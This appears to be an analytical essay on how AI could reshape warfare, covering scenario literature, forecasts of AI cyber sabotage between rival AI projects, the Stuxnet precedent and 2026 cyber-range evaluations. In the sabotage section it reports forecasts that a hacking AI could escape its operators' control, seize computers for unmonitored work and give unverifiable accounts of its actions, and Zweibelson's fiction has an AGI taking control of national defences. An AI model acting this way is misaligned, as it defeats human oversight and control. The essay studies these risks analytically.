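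In Superintelligence Strategy, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect a state that faces a rival's AI monopoly to sabotage the leading project while it still can. They want governments to use intelligence operations and targeted disruption to detect and deter AI projects that threaten the balance of power. Sabotage therefore comes before every other military function, and it does not require superhuman AI because spies, hackers and missiles already exist. The argument does not depend on when superintelligence arrives, since expecting it could be enough to prompt an attack.

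Both texts compare the holder of superintelligence with the Spanish conquistadors. Aschenbrenner counts about 500 Spaniards with Cortés against an empire of several million, and about 300 with Pizarro. These numbers leave out Cortés's many thousands of Indigenous allies and the smallpox that killed a large part of the Aztec population. Aschenbrenner partly accounts for the allies by crediting the Spaniards with diplomatic cunning as well as better technology, and he expects superintelligence to be just as good at persuading generals and voters. But the conquistadors already had their steel and horses when they arrived, as the Gulf War coalition already had its technology in 1991.

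### RAND's wonder weapon

Jim Mitre, a vice president at the nonprofit research organisation RAND, told a US Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that AGI might emerge soon enough to be worth planning for. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked what the government would do if, within a few years, a company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 percent of humans. He posed this as a planning question and did not forecast when it would happen. His testimony draws on a paper he wrote with his colleague Joel Predd.

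Two of the five problems concern the order of adoption. The first is the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon" that gives a decisive advantage to whoever has it first. Mitre's only example is a model so good at finding and exploiting cyber weaknesses that it allows "a splendid first cyber strike". The phrase adapts a Cold War term for a nuclear attack that destroys the enemy's nuclear weapons before they can be launched.

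Mitre describes a strike that "completely disables a retaliatory cyberstrike", so the victim cannot respond in kind. He does not say that it would disable missiles, submarines or aircraft. Amadori and colleagues list a broader version, in which cyber attacks disable "retaliatory capabilities" in general. An attack on an opponent's hackers is much easier to imagine than one that also reaches nuclear submarines at sea, but only the second would come close to giving the attacker a decisive strategic advantage.

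The second problem is what Mitre calls systemic shifts, which come from using AGI widely. He cites the political scientist Michael Horowitz's history of military innovation to support a view of adoption much like Jeffrey Ding's. Over time, adoption could change the balance between hiding forces and finding them, between precise weapons and massed ones, and between central and decentralised command. Mitre thinks software could cause an early shock and expects a larger, slower change that favours whoever adopts AGI best, but he gives no dates for either.

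Mitre's advice suggests that the military uses were still largely unknown in 2025. In the spoken version of his testimony, he urged the government to look for specific applications and possible "pathways to a wonder weapon". Operators would need enough computing power, suitable networks and a chance to experiment with the models. He also wanted plans for bad surprises, including a Chinese lead and a loss of control over an AI. RAND has since rehearsed such surprises in the crisis games that Predd and colleagues describe.

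### Four competitions in future warfare

In a January 2026 RAND report, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues examine the slower changes in more detail. They divide warfare into four competitions: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. They suggest that AI could make mass, deception, mission command and cyber resilience more valuable. They present the report as a framework and a preliminary assessment, and give no timetable.

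If AI can do the thinking that pilots and operators do now, a force no longer needs a trained person for every aircraft, so large numbers of cheap machines become practical. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes RAND's example of 950 simple drones defeating a more sophisticated force, and says the calculation uses a model from the First World War.

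Frederick Lanchester's square law is the model of this kind from that period. If side A has *a* drones that each destroy α enemy drones per minute, and side B has *b* drones that each destroy β, then A loses β*b* drones per minute and B loses α*a*. As long as every drone can fire at any enemy drone, α*a*² − β*b*² stays constant throughout the fight. Side A wins if this quantity is positive, and side B wins if it is negative. A force's strength is therefore the quality of its drones multiplied by the square of their number.

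To match 950 cheap drones, 300 better ones would each have to be about ten times as effective, because (950/300)² is roughly 10. With 500 better drones, each would have to be about 3.6 times as effective. Under the law, a big enough difference in quality reverses the result, although ScienceBlog says that the cheaper swarm wins "every time". The law assumes that the drones can all fight at once. In a series of single duels, strength grows only in proportion to numbers, so the 300 better drones would need to be just 3.2 times as effective.

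AI matters here because it could coordinate hundreds of drones well enough to make the square law apply, but a country would still have to build the 950 drones. The finding therefore implies that the advantage would go to a country with many factories, which may not be the country with the best model.

Better analysis should make forces easier to find, and Aschenbrenner relies on this when he describes AI locating mobile launchers and submarines. But the side that is hiding could also use AI to fabricate radio traffic, coordinate decoys and plant false images until the searcher no longer knows which signals to believe. Amadori and colleagues' "fog-of-war machines" would do this on a large scale. If AI improves deception more than detection, even superhuman intelligence analysis will fail to expose an opponent's whole arsenal.

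A commander with a superhuman planner might want to direct every unit from one headquarters. Under mission command, the opposite practice, the commander states an aim and subordinates decide how to achieve it. Mission command would probably remain useful if an enemy can jam or corrupt the links between headquarters and the front, because the units that depend most on the central planner would suffer most.

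**Cyber offence and defence.** Resilience, the ability to keep operating or recover quickly after an intruder gets in, is the natural answer to the first cyber strike Mitre describes. An attacker might enter every network it targets and still gain little if the defenders can restore their systems from clean copies or fight for a few days without them. Heitzenrater and colleagues give some reason to doubt that the wonder weapon in RAND's own earlier work would stay decisive for long against a prepared opponent.

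The four findings are consistent with armed forces adopting software first, but they suggest that the side with better software may still lose to one with more equipment, better decoys, sturdier networks or junior officers who act more independently.

### Two scenarios from the military colleges

Two scenarios from 2026 come from writers close to the US Marine Corps, and both depart from the usual order.

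*Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson, 2026), an article for Marine Corps University Press, opens with a fictional timeline in which OpenAI announces a preliminary AGI in late 2026. Zweibelson uses "AGI" to mean a system far beyond the smartest humans, which other writers call superintelligence. China announces its own AGI in 2027, developed partly through theft, and the US government uses emergency powers to seize OpenAI's. Between 2028 and 2030 both countries apply the technology to medicine, economic growth, science and advanced defence systems. By 2030 the United States has defences that make any incoming weapon harmless, including hypersonic ones.

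The AGI then asks for control of all American defence systems, arguing that only it can stop the Chinese AGI. It takes over on 27 May 2030. Within 12 hours the Chinese AGI judges the threat to be nearly certain and responds. The two destroy each other invisibly, and almost all advanced technology stops working within hours. A rule that no AGI may harm a human being holds throughout, but the survivors are left with seventeenth-century technology.

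In Zweibelson's story, the new weapons come before the decisive digital attack, the reverse of the order in *AI 2027*. The perfect missile shield is useless because the attack does not involve missiles. Zweibelson does not explain how one program could wreck nearly every machine in a country, including those with no network connection. He uses the story to introduce his argument that strategists need a new philosophy of war, and it has little value as a forecast of particular weapons. But it does raise a possibility that the other texts neglect. Command of the armed forces is the function that needs the least new equipment, yet commanders may be slowest to hand it to an AI because doing so is so dangerous.

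In *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, describes a war after 2030. In the first seconds, AI agents defend their own side's data and attack the enemy's systems, and a similar fight begins in space. Thousands of drone swarms start probing at the same time. The first few million drones find the enemy's defences and are destroyed. The next few million attack, some of them opening corridors for missiles and aircraft, and soldiers on the ground come last.

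Lacey also puts cyber operations first, but he is ordering events within a war between forces that are already fully equipped, so his sequence is little guide to which function an army will adopt first. His scenario requires millions of drones to be in position before the war starts. He answers doubts about supply by pointing out that Ukraine, with an economy he puts at 1/125 the size of America's, makes eight million drones a year. He concludes that American industry, "once geared for war", could make hundreds of millions without any help from AGI, though he does not say how long it would take to gear up.

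Lacey also expects the AI to retrain itself during the fighting and perhaps become ten times better at war by the end of the first day. But in his scenario, both sides attack each other's computers from the first moment, and the retraining would need those computers. He is more cautious about how the war would end. Both sides may run out of drones and missiles before either gives in, or the AI may fail when it meets something outside its training data. Either way, the war returns to ordinary ground forces.

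He quotes AI executives who expect AGI between 2026 and 2030, and doubles the most pessimistic estimate to reach 2035 at the latest. Doubling a forecast is a reasonable way to adjust for optimism, but it does not produce an upper limit. He then argues that the date hardly matters, because the US military can use its recorded exercises, tests and simulations to train an AI specialised in war, which "may arrive before Christmas". That date would apply only to the model, and everything else his opening attack requires would still have to follow.

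### Slower adoption, and a different list

Dan Tadross and Jared Jonker, executives at Scale AI, give a much less dramatic account of present-day forces in a paper that The Washington Times (2026) reported on in January. They write that large language models in national security mostly help "clever junior staffers" to summarise emails and draft memos. In their account, forces fighting a war in 2026 would have superb sensors and weapons but could not connect them quickly. Tadross and Jonker expect networks of AI agents to monitor the battlefield, plan and act faster than any officer. Scale AI has a commercial interest in selling such systems but gains little by exaggerating how badly today's tools perform, so their description of the obstacle is more credible than their forecast.

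Lacey regards the same paper as the only major work that comes close to capturing the scale of the change, but thinks it doesn't go far enough because the humans in it keep the power to intervene. The disagreement is partly about the starting point, since Tadross and Jonker begin with equipment that does not connect and Lacey begins with a force that is already fully connected. Progress could also stall before either future arrives, as in the Centre for Future Generations' slump scenario.

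OpenAI's paper by Pruet and colleagues starts with a different set of capabilities again. Those it ranks as most important for statecraft include faster scientific discovery, better planning and coordination in strategic competition, and sharper situational awareness, the ability to perceive, understand and anticipate events. The paper treats cyber security separately, as an established concern. This choice may reflect its interest in governments more than armies, but it still shows that putting hacking first is a judgement on which people who know the technology well can differ.

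The other texts draw on one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent texts. Zweibelson's comparison of AGI to the step from atomic to thermonuclear weapons comes from Aschenbrenner. Lacey cites both *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* and calls their timelines "remarkably accurate" so far. Amadori and colleagues compiled their list of weapons from Aschenbrenner and RAND. The case that cyber operations will come first therefore depends on the reasons given for it.

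### Functions, dates and claimed effects

The table groups the claims by military function. "No date" means the text gives no year for that use, even if it predicts when AGI or superintelligence will arrive.

| Function | Text | Date | Claimed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage of AI projects | *Superintelligence Strategy* | No date; before a rival reaches superintelligence | Prevents a strategic monopoly |
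| Cyber operations | *AI 2027* | February 2027 | Thousands of copies exploit weaknesses faster than defenders can react |
| Cyber operations | Aschenbrenner | No date; soon after superintelligence, expected by 2030 | Shuts down an opponent's armed forces |
| Cyber operations | Mitre | No date | Prevents retaliation by cyber attack |
| Cyber operations | Small Wars Journal | After 2030 | Opens the war within seconds, alongside drones |
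| Cyber defence | Heitzenrater and colleagues | No date | Resilience gains value |
| Intelligence and situational awareness | *AI 2027* | 2028 at full scale | Works through the backlog of data on enemies |
| Intelligence and situational awareness | OpenAI | No date | Helps states to anticipate events |
| Hiding and finding | Heitzenrater and colleagues | No date | Deception gains value |
| Planning and coordination | OpenAI | No date | Strengthens a state in complex strategic competition |
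| Command | *AI 2027* | December 2027 to 2028 | AI advises military leaders and wins every wargame |
| Command | Zweibelson | 27 May 2030 | AI controls all US defences; mutual destruction follows |
| Weapons research | Zweibelson | 2028–2030 | Makes incoming weapons harmless |
| Weapons research | Situational Awareness | The 2030s | A century of military progress in under a decade |
| Drones and robots | *AI 2027* | May 2028 or 2029, depending on the ending | A robot army or new arsenals |
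| Drones and robots | Aschenbrenner | No date; robots delayed by a few years at most | Overwhelms opponents, including nuclear powers |
| Drones and robots | Heitzenrater and colleagues | No date | Mass gains value against quality |
| Drones and robots | Small Wars Journal | After 2030 | Millions of drones wear down the enemy, perhaps without a decision |

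## Cyber sabotage of a rival's AI programme

*AI 2027* quantifies only one early military effect, the damage that each country's hacking AIs do to the other's AI research. The figures come from a supplement, *Security Forecast*, by Romeo Dean, one of the scenario's five co-authors. Dean (2025) estimates how well the AIs of OpenBrain and DeepCent can hack at six dates between December 2024 and December 2027, and how much each side slows the other down. He follows the scenario's race ending and warns that many of his predictions are highly uncertain.

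### From hacking contests to a hacking horizon

Dean starts with Cybench, a set of 40 problems from four professional hacking competitions. In these "capture the flag" contests, a team must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The fastest team's time ranged from 2 minutes to 25 hours, depending on the problem. Dean lets the AI submit up to ten answers per problem, as long as using it costs no more than hiring people to do the same work. He fits an S-shaped curve to the scores and projects that the score of OpenBrain's best model will rise from 40 percent in December 2024 to 80 percent in December 2025 and 100 percent in December 2026.

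Once a model has a perfect score, the test cannot measure further improvement. Dean therefore converts scores into a hacking horizon, which is the time a top professional team of five would take on tasks that the AI completes half the time. Contest problems are better specified than real operations, so he treats near-perfect success on them as equivalent to 50 percent success on real tasks. Contest problems also always have a solution, whereas a team attacking a real network might have to try about five equally long approaches before one works, so he divides the contest time by five. An AI that solves every Cybench problem, including the 25-hour one, gets a horizon of 5 hours.

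The division by five is debatable, because false starts make a real operation longer without making any single approach harder, and an AI running as thousands of copies could try all five approaches at once. But Dean applies the same correction to both countries, so it makes little difference to the comparison.

To go beyond Cybench, Dean uses the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research advances with AI help than without it. He assumes that hacking skill rises with the multiplier. This is plausible, since both depend heavily on coding, but it means the 2027 horizons are forecasts of research speed and are not based on any hacking test.

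Dean also translates horizons into numbers of human hackers. A horizon of *H* hours is equivalent to a team of 5*H*/*T* people working for *T* hours. OpenBrain's horizon in August 2027 is 400 hours, and five people working that long do 2,000 hours of work. Dean concludes that the AI could do what a top team of 250 hackers could do in an 8-hour day. For a month, which he counts as 200 hours, the equivalent team is 10 people.

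This assumes that 250 people working for a day can replace five people working for ten weeks. Dean recognises that large teams include weaker members and that some work has to happen in sequence, but he guesses that the benefits of specialisation cancel this out. A more serious problem is that his conversion ignores a difference in reliability. The horizon requires the AI to succeed half the time, but his definition of equivalent hackers requires it to handle 95 percent of the team's tasks. Some of the Chinese figures also don't fit the formula. DeepCent's horizon of 4,000 hours in December 2027 should equal 2,500 hackers for a day, but his table has 5,000. The hacker counts are therefore rough illustrations, and the horizons are the better basis for comparing the two sides.

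### A small American lead until the last months of 2027

| Date | US horizon | Chinese horizon | US advantage | Forecast slowdown of China's project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 5 hours | 2 hours | 2.5 times | 2% |
| April 2027 | 24 hours | 10 hours | 2.4 times | 3% |
| August 2027 | 400 hours | 100 hours | 4 times | 10% |
| December 2027 | 200,000 hours | 4,000 hours | 50 times | 40% |

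The early horizons are plausible, given that AI models broke into real companies' networks during tests in 2026. But sabotage depends on the attacker's lead over the defender, and the American lead stays between 2.4x and 4x until August.

Dean's evidence for how large an advantage an attacker needs comes from a poll of about ten people at an online AI security forecasting session in January 2025. They estimated how long the American AI's horizon would have to be, in a cyber war where China's AI had a horizon of one day, for the United States to gain at least an extra month's lead within three months. The group's answer was 23.2 days. Dean treats a month gained in three as a slowdown of roughly 33 percent and takes the poll to mean that an attacker needs an advantage of roughly 10 to 50 times.

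If the advantage grows at a steady percentage rate between August and December, it passes a factor of 23 only about five weeks before it reaches the December figure. On these numbers, sabotage becomes effective at almost the same time as the leader reaches superintelligence, so it can do little to help the leader get there first.

Ten people are a small sample, and they were judging a situation in which the defender's AI had a horizon of one day. In December 2027 China's AI has a horizon of 4,000 hours, about two years of full-time work for a team of five. A defender that good could find and repair many of its own weaknesses, so the attacker might need a larger advantage. The American horizon of 200,000 hours, about a century of full-time work for five people, is even harder to interpret because nobody could check whether an AI succeeds at half of such tasks.

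The 50-fold advantage also depends on a low figure for China. Between August and December, OpenBrain's multiplier rises 40-fold, from 25 to 1,000, while its horizon rises 500-fold. If the horizon grows as a power of the multiplier, the exponent is ln 500 / ln 40, or about 1.7. DeepCent's multiplier in December is 200, eight times OpenBrain's in August, so its horizon should be about 33 times OpenBrain's August horizon, or 13,000 hours. Dean's December figure is only 4,000, although the same method gives DeepCent about 80 hours in August, reasonably close to his 100. With 13,000 hours, the American advantage would be about 15-fold, which is within the range Dean draws from the poll but below the 23-fold advantage the group gave.

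### What a 40 percent slowdown would delay

Dean measures a slowdown as the percentage by which sabotage reduces the rival's progress multiplier. DeepCent's multiplier is 10 in August 2027 and 200 in December. If sabotage reduced the December multiplier by 40 percent, it would otherwise have been 200/0.6, or about 333. The attack slows China's project considerably, but it still becomes 20 times faster in four months.

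If the multiplier would have grown exponentially from 10 to 333 without the attack, it would have passed 200 about two and a half weeks before the December date, so the sabotage delays DeepCent by that long.

Another estimate uses an example from Kokotajlo and colleagues, who point out that faster research reaches diminishing returns and physical limits sooner. If ordinary research would reach these limits in five to ten years, research at 100 times the speed would reach them in 18 to 37 days. By the same arithmetic, DeepCent would reach them in 9 to 18 days at a multiplier of 200, and in about 5 to 11 days at 333. The attack would gain the United States four to seven days.

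These delays look small partly because the scenario moves so quickly. With the attack, OpenBrain does research five times as fast as DeepCent rather than three times, and the gap would keep widening until one side reached a limit. But a lead of weeks is useful only if the leader can do something decisive in that time, and even the robot army in the slowdown ending takes longer to build.

A footnote in the forecast appears to contain a mistake. Dean gives the example of August 2027, when China has slowed American progress to a multiplier of 25 from what would have been 27.78. That is a loss of 10 percent, but his table gives a 3 percent loss for that month, which would make the multiplier without sabotage 25.8. The 10 percent figure is for American attacks on China. The mistake changes little, and the example confirms that the multipliers in the table already include the effects of sabotage,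 so it would be wrong to take another 40 percent off China's 200.

The figures for attacks on the United States are harder to reconcile with the argument of *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which the saboteur is usually the state that is behind. In Dean's forecast, the side behind in AI is also behind in hacking, and in December DeepCent slows OpenBrain by only 5 percent. Under that forecast, AI hacking would mainly help the leader extend its lead. A state trying to prevent a monopoly would have to act much earlier or rely on spies and missiles.

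### Attacking an isolated site

In the story, DeepCent moves its work to a guarded zone beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. By February 2027 the zone holds 40 percent of China's AI computing power and has no connections to outside networks. This isolation helps explain why the President's retaliatory cyber attacks fail that month, and Dean's 3 percent slowdown for April is consistent with their failure. In October, opponents of a pause at OpenBrain have access to the best hacking AI in the world, but they still tell the oversight committee that sabotaging the Chinese project is "likely to require kinetic strikes".

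Two months later in Dean's scenario, hacking slows the same project by 40 percent. He expects the attacks to begin in 2026 with minor corruption of training data. In 2027 both sides plant bugs meant to stay hidden for weeks or months, and later they attack more openly. China's defences improve over the same period, and by December DeepCent reaches the highest of the five security levels that Dean adapts from RAND. A project at this level should have a 95 percent chance of preventing the most capable states from stealing its model within two months, even if they use about 1,000 people and up to $1 billion. In Dean's table, OpenBrain's AI is equivalent to 6,000 top hackers working for a month. If the hacker counts are even roughly right, the attack is larger than these defences are designed to withstand.

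The attackers still need a way in, however many there are. Dean estimates that the United States loses its last spy among DeepCent's key researchers in May 2027. The security poll gave a 32 percent chance that a group of 200 top researchers in a Chinese government project would include at least one spy or coerced person, compared with 51 percent for an American project. A technician or supplier might still carry something into the zone. For the slowdown ending, Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest attacking the supply of new chips, the few humans involved, and the zone's electricity or other resources. Each would probably require agents, front companies or physical access, which an intelligence service needs time to build up.

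Sabotage also works in the slowdown ending, with a much smaller technical lead. In December 2027, the two projects have AIs of similar ability and are in a "cyberwarfare deadlock", yet China is slowed by about 25 percent, according to a footnote. By February 2028 the figure is 40 percent, although OpenBrain's multiplier is only 200 to DeepCent's 150. Under the power law above, those multipliers imply a hacking advantage of about 1.6 times, far below the 23 times in the poll. OpenBrain has five times as much computing power and can use hundreds of thousands of agents, which might explain part of the difference.

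A better explanation is that both percentages include the time and computing power DeepCent loses by defending itself. It has to test the same dataset many times in case someone has poisoned it, which takes time even if nobody has. Fear of attack also limits the computing power it can use. In August 2027, the zone holds 60 percent of China's AI computing power, and DeepCent uses another 15 percent elsewhere for less sensitive work. China leaves chips at insecure sites out of the project, and these could account for as much as a quarter of its total computing power.

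This part of the slowdown could come early, because it requires only that the rival believe in the threat, not superhuman AI or a successful attack. But the attacker also slows down to protect itself, as OpenBrain does in the slowdown ending, though by less than DeepCent.

A government would also need to trust the AI that carries out the sabotage. The group Dean polled thought an AI with a horizon of about 271 days could take control of its own server, even in a data centre secured against ordinary state operations. Dean converts this to roughly 3,000 hours, which OpenBrain's AI reaches around October 2027. It could therefore escape its operators' control before it had the 23-fold advantage over China. For December, he gives it an 80 percent chance of seizing some of OpenBrain's computers for unmonitored work and a 50 percent chance of controlling an entire cluster. Officials would have to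 rely on this AI's own account of the damage it had done inside a closed Chinese site, and they would have few ways to check it.

### Stuxnet

The best-documented attempt to slow a rival's strategic programme by hacking is Stuxnet, the American and Israeli computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant resembled DeepCent's zone in that its control systems had no connection to the internet. The worm probably arrived on a removable drive that somebody had used in an infected computer.

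Stuxnet took years to prepare. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues at Symantec, traces the project back to November 2005, about four years before the main damage, when its operators registered the servers that would communicate with the worm. Somebody submitted an early version to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007. The known later versions date from June 2009 to April 2010 and used a different method of attack, which suggests that the early version had not fully achieved its purpose.

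*Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) uses inspection reports to estimate the damage from Stuxnet. The malware changed the speed of the centrifuges for short periods, weeks apart, and disabled the alarms that would have alerted the operators. In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, or 11.5 percent of the 8,692 it had installed at the peak. This centrifuge model was already unreliable, and up to 10 percent could fail in a normal year. Albright and colleagues thought Stuxnet could reasonably explain the breakage but could not prove it.

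Although a tenth of the equipment was broken, Iran's output of enriched uranium rose during the same months and stayed at the higher level, still far below what the machines were designed to produce. However, the plant needed more raw material for each unit of product, and in August 2010 six of the 18 groups of centrifuges in the worst-hit section were still out of use. Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011) reported an update in which the same analysts called the effect "significant" but acknowledged that Iran had continued to stockpile uranium. Later that year, Albright and Stricker judged in *Iran's Nuclear Program in 2011* that Iran had "largely recovered", although the attack might have delayed the plant's expansion and the introduction of better centrifuges.

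In the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University puts the total setback to Iran's nuclear programme at less than three months. According to ISSF, a forum that reviews security scholarship, the attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran only tens of millions. Both sides valued the programme at around $10 billion a year, so the attackers may still have thought the money well spent. Their greatest expense was intelligence, because they had to know how Iran ran its centrifuges in practice, and engineers usually pass on such knowledge in person rather than store it on a computer.

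A superhuman AI might do better against DeepCent than Stuxnet did against Natanz. Skilled labour was the main cost of Stuxnet, and thousands of copies of a hacking model would make that labour cheap. OpenBrain would also know a lot about its target, because it trains similar models and DeepCent built its programme on the stolen Agent-2. But DeepCent could restore deleted code or data from a clean copy, whereas a damaged centrifuge needs a physical replacement. To cause a long delay, the attackers would probably have to corrupt the research without anyone noticing.

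Such sabotage has a precedent that predates Stuxnet. *Fast16 Malware* (Schneier, 2026) describes a program, probably American, that was used against Iran. It silently altered the results of high-precision calculations and physical simulations, and could cause anything from faulty research to damaged equipment. Paganini's *Fast16* dates the program to 2005 and quotes researchers who regard it as a forerunner of attacks on very expensive scientific computing. Training a leading AI model is computing of that kind. DeepCent could protect itself by repeating important experiments on separate machines and comparing the results, but this would use up time and chips.

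It is uncertain how long any advantage would last. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) concludes that the cyber domain is too varied for a single answer on whether AI will favour offence or defence. Dean tentatively expects both countries to approach a point in 2028 where defence has the advantage. If he is right, sabotage could produce a 40 percent slowdown from around the end of 2027, but perhaps only for a matter of months.

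A setback of three months made little difference to Iran, whose nuclear programme had been running for years. It would matter far more in *AI 2027*, where DeepCent is only two or three months behind and such a delay would roughly double the gap. But the attackers would have to get results much faster than Stuxnet's developers did, because only ten months separate the failed attacks of February 2027 from the 40 percent slowdown in December. An AI might write the malicious code in an afternoon but then have to wait for the next shipment of chips to carry it into the zone.

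## Cyber attacks meant to blind or disarm a military

Sabotaging a rival's AI research can at best delay it, but in some scenarios hacking decides a war. In *AI 2027*, officials ask in August 2027 whether a six-month AI lead could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless". Aschenbrenner thinks the first superintelligences might shut down an opponent's forces within months of being built.

Blinding a military is much easier than disarming it. A blinded force has lost its radar picture, satellite links or contact with headquarters but can still fire its weapons, while a disarmed force cannot. Britain has long prepared for a loss of contact. Each prime minister writes letters telling the captains of the country's missile submarines what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. A hacker who silenced every military transmitter in Britain would leave those submarines out of contact but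 fully armed. A decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear state would require disarming it. Blinding helps an attacker only while it lasts, and only if other forces are ready to use the time.

### What such an attack needs

The attacker first needs access. Armed forces keep their most important networks separate from the internet and often from one another, so breaking into one may not help an intruder reach the next. Getting in may require a person or a piece of equipment on the inside, as it did at Natanz.

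The attacker also has to understand each system. Anyone can buy ordinary office software and study it at home, but a rival may have only a few dozen air-defence radars of a given type, some of them modified by their crews. To learn how such a radar behaves, an attacker needs documents, a captured set or long observation. A superhuman AI could infer a great deal from fragments of this information, but it could not deduce which software version a particular battery had installed.

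The effects of a cyber attack must also coincide with the movements of other forces. Crews recover by restarting their computers and switching to spare radios, so if a radar is down for forty minutes, the aircraft have to pass it in that time. Preparing aircraft and ships takes days or weeks, and the opponent may notice and go on alert. This can mean turning on reserve equipment that the attacker has never seen in operation.

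Finally, the attacker needs to confirm that the attack has worked before sending in pilots or risking nuclear retaliation. A silent radar may be broken, or its crew may have switched it off. Defenders who have discovered an intruder may send back false signs of success. The attacker could rehearse on copies of the target, but a full rehearsal on the real systems would reveal the attack.

These difficulties grow with the number of targets. If a disarming attack has to disable 20 systems and has an independent 95 percent chance against each, its chance of disabling all 20 is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36 percent. For a 90 percent chance of complete success, the attacker would need about 99.5 percent reliability against each system. Shared software would improve these odds, since one flaw might give access to every system that uses it. An attacker can tolerate a failure or two when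 blinding an air-defence network for a night, but not when trying to disable every nuclear missile.

### The tests of 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks built for practice attacks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human an estimated 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The network was small and weakly defended, with no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The model failed to finish a second range, built around the kind of computers that run industrial machinery, but it got stuck in the office part of that network, so the result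 is weak evidence of how well it can attack the machinery. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, a later version finished both ranges and completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts.

AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with help from a security company. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for the model to find, but the builders of Zero Energy deliberately left none. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

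*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the test range "to hold for a lot longer".

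*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several conditions that helped the models. The individual computers ran automatic protection, but no person or AI responded to the intrusion. One of the operating system's security features was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software updates dated from before September. The network was small, had no real users and used none of the cloud services on which most organisations depend. The designers had intended the models to break into the outer computers first, but a setup error let them reach protected services without doing so.

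Other test conditions probably kept the results below what a state could achieve. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, and it expects that human guidance, larger budgets or better supporting software could improve performance. AISI also switched off the models' safeguards, but a military attacker would have the same advantage because its own model would not refuse the work.

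Twelve successes in twelve runs are too few to show that the model is reliable enough for a disarming attack. A model that succeeds 78 percent of the time would still succeed in all 12 runs about one time in 20. To show with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is at least 99.5 percent, AISI would need about 600 successes in a row, and the result would apply only to this one network.

GPT-6 Astra did less well on real products. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a September 2026 report from the security company Irregular, describes tests in which a model must find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Astra succeeded on 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, but on none in the top category, "Elite". This was still a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had succeeded on between 14 and 17 percent in each of the first three categories.

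AISI said its findings support OpenAI's decision to rate the two Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability. A model qualifies for that rating if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Zero Energy is evidence that the models meet the second condition, but it cannot show that they meet the first because its network was a simulation.

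In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the live network of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes this as a complete attack carried out autonomously. Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during tests that summer. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) notes that in most of these incidents the models used basic means, such as already exposed passwords.

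The tests cover only part of what a military attack requires. The models in Zero Energy began with a connection to the target network, and the computers ran Windows, which every model developer can study. Success was easy to confirm because the goal was to recover one particular password record, and nothing had to happen at a set time. The large change is in cost, since attacks on 1,000 networks like this one would total $168,000 at $168 each, far less than Stuxnet cost for one plant. Human agents, captured equipment and patient observation would be as expensive as before.

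### How long a lead lasts

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so a determined government can have AI at least as capable as the best of these models. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put the gap for two earlier models at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

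The officials in *AI 2027* worry about a lead of about this length. AISI's tests give an idea of the advantage it would bring. The April result and the November runs on Zero Energy are about seven months apart. A government that far behind would have a model that completes an attack on a weakly defended network three times in ten, while the leader's model gets through a hardened one every time. If AI progress speeds up, a six-month lead will produce an even larger difference in skill.

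For the United States and China, the lag of open-weight models is a rough guide at best. The figures cover only published models, and a state working with a company's unreleased models might lead by more. A major power could also train its own model or steal one, so it would not depend on open-weight models.

The leader also needs part of its lead to prepare. A delay as long as ChatGPT's on GenAI.mil would use up all of it. A cyber command with its own contracts could move much faster, but would then have to gain access to its targets and study them. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, warns that AI can compress and automate work that once took months of reconnaissance. This is more plausible for studying software than for placing an agent in a radar factory.

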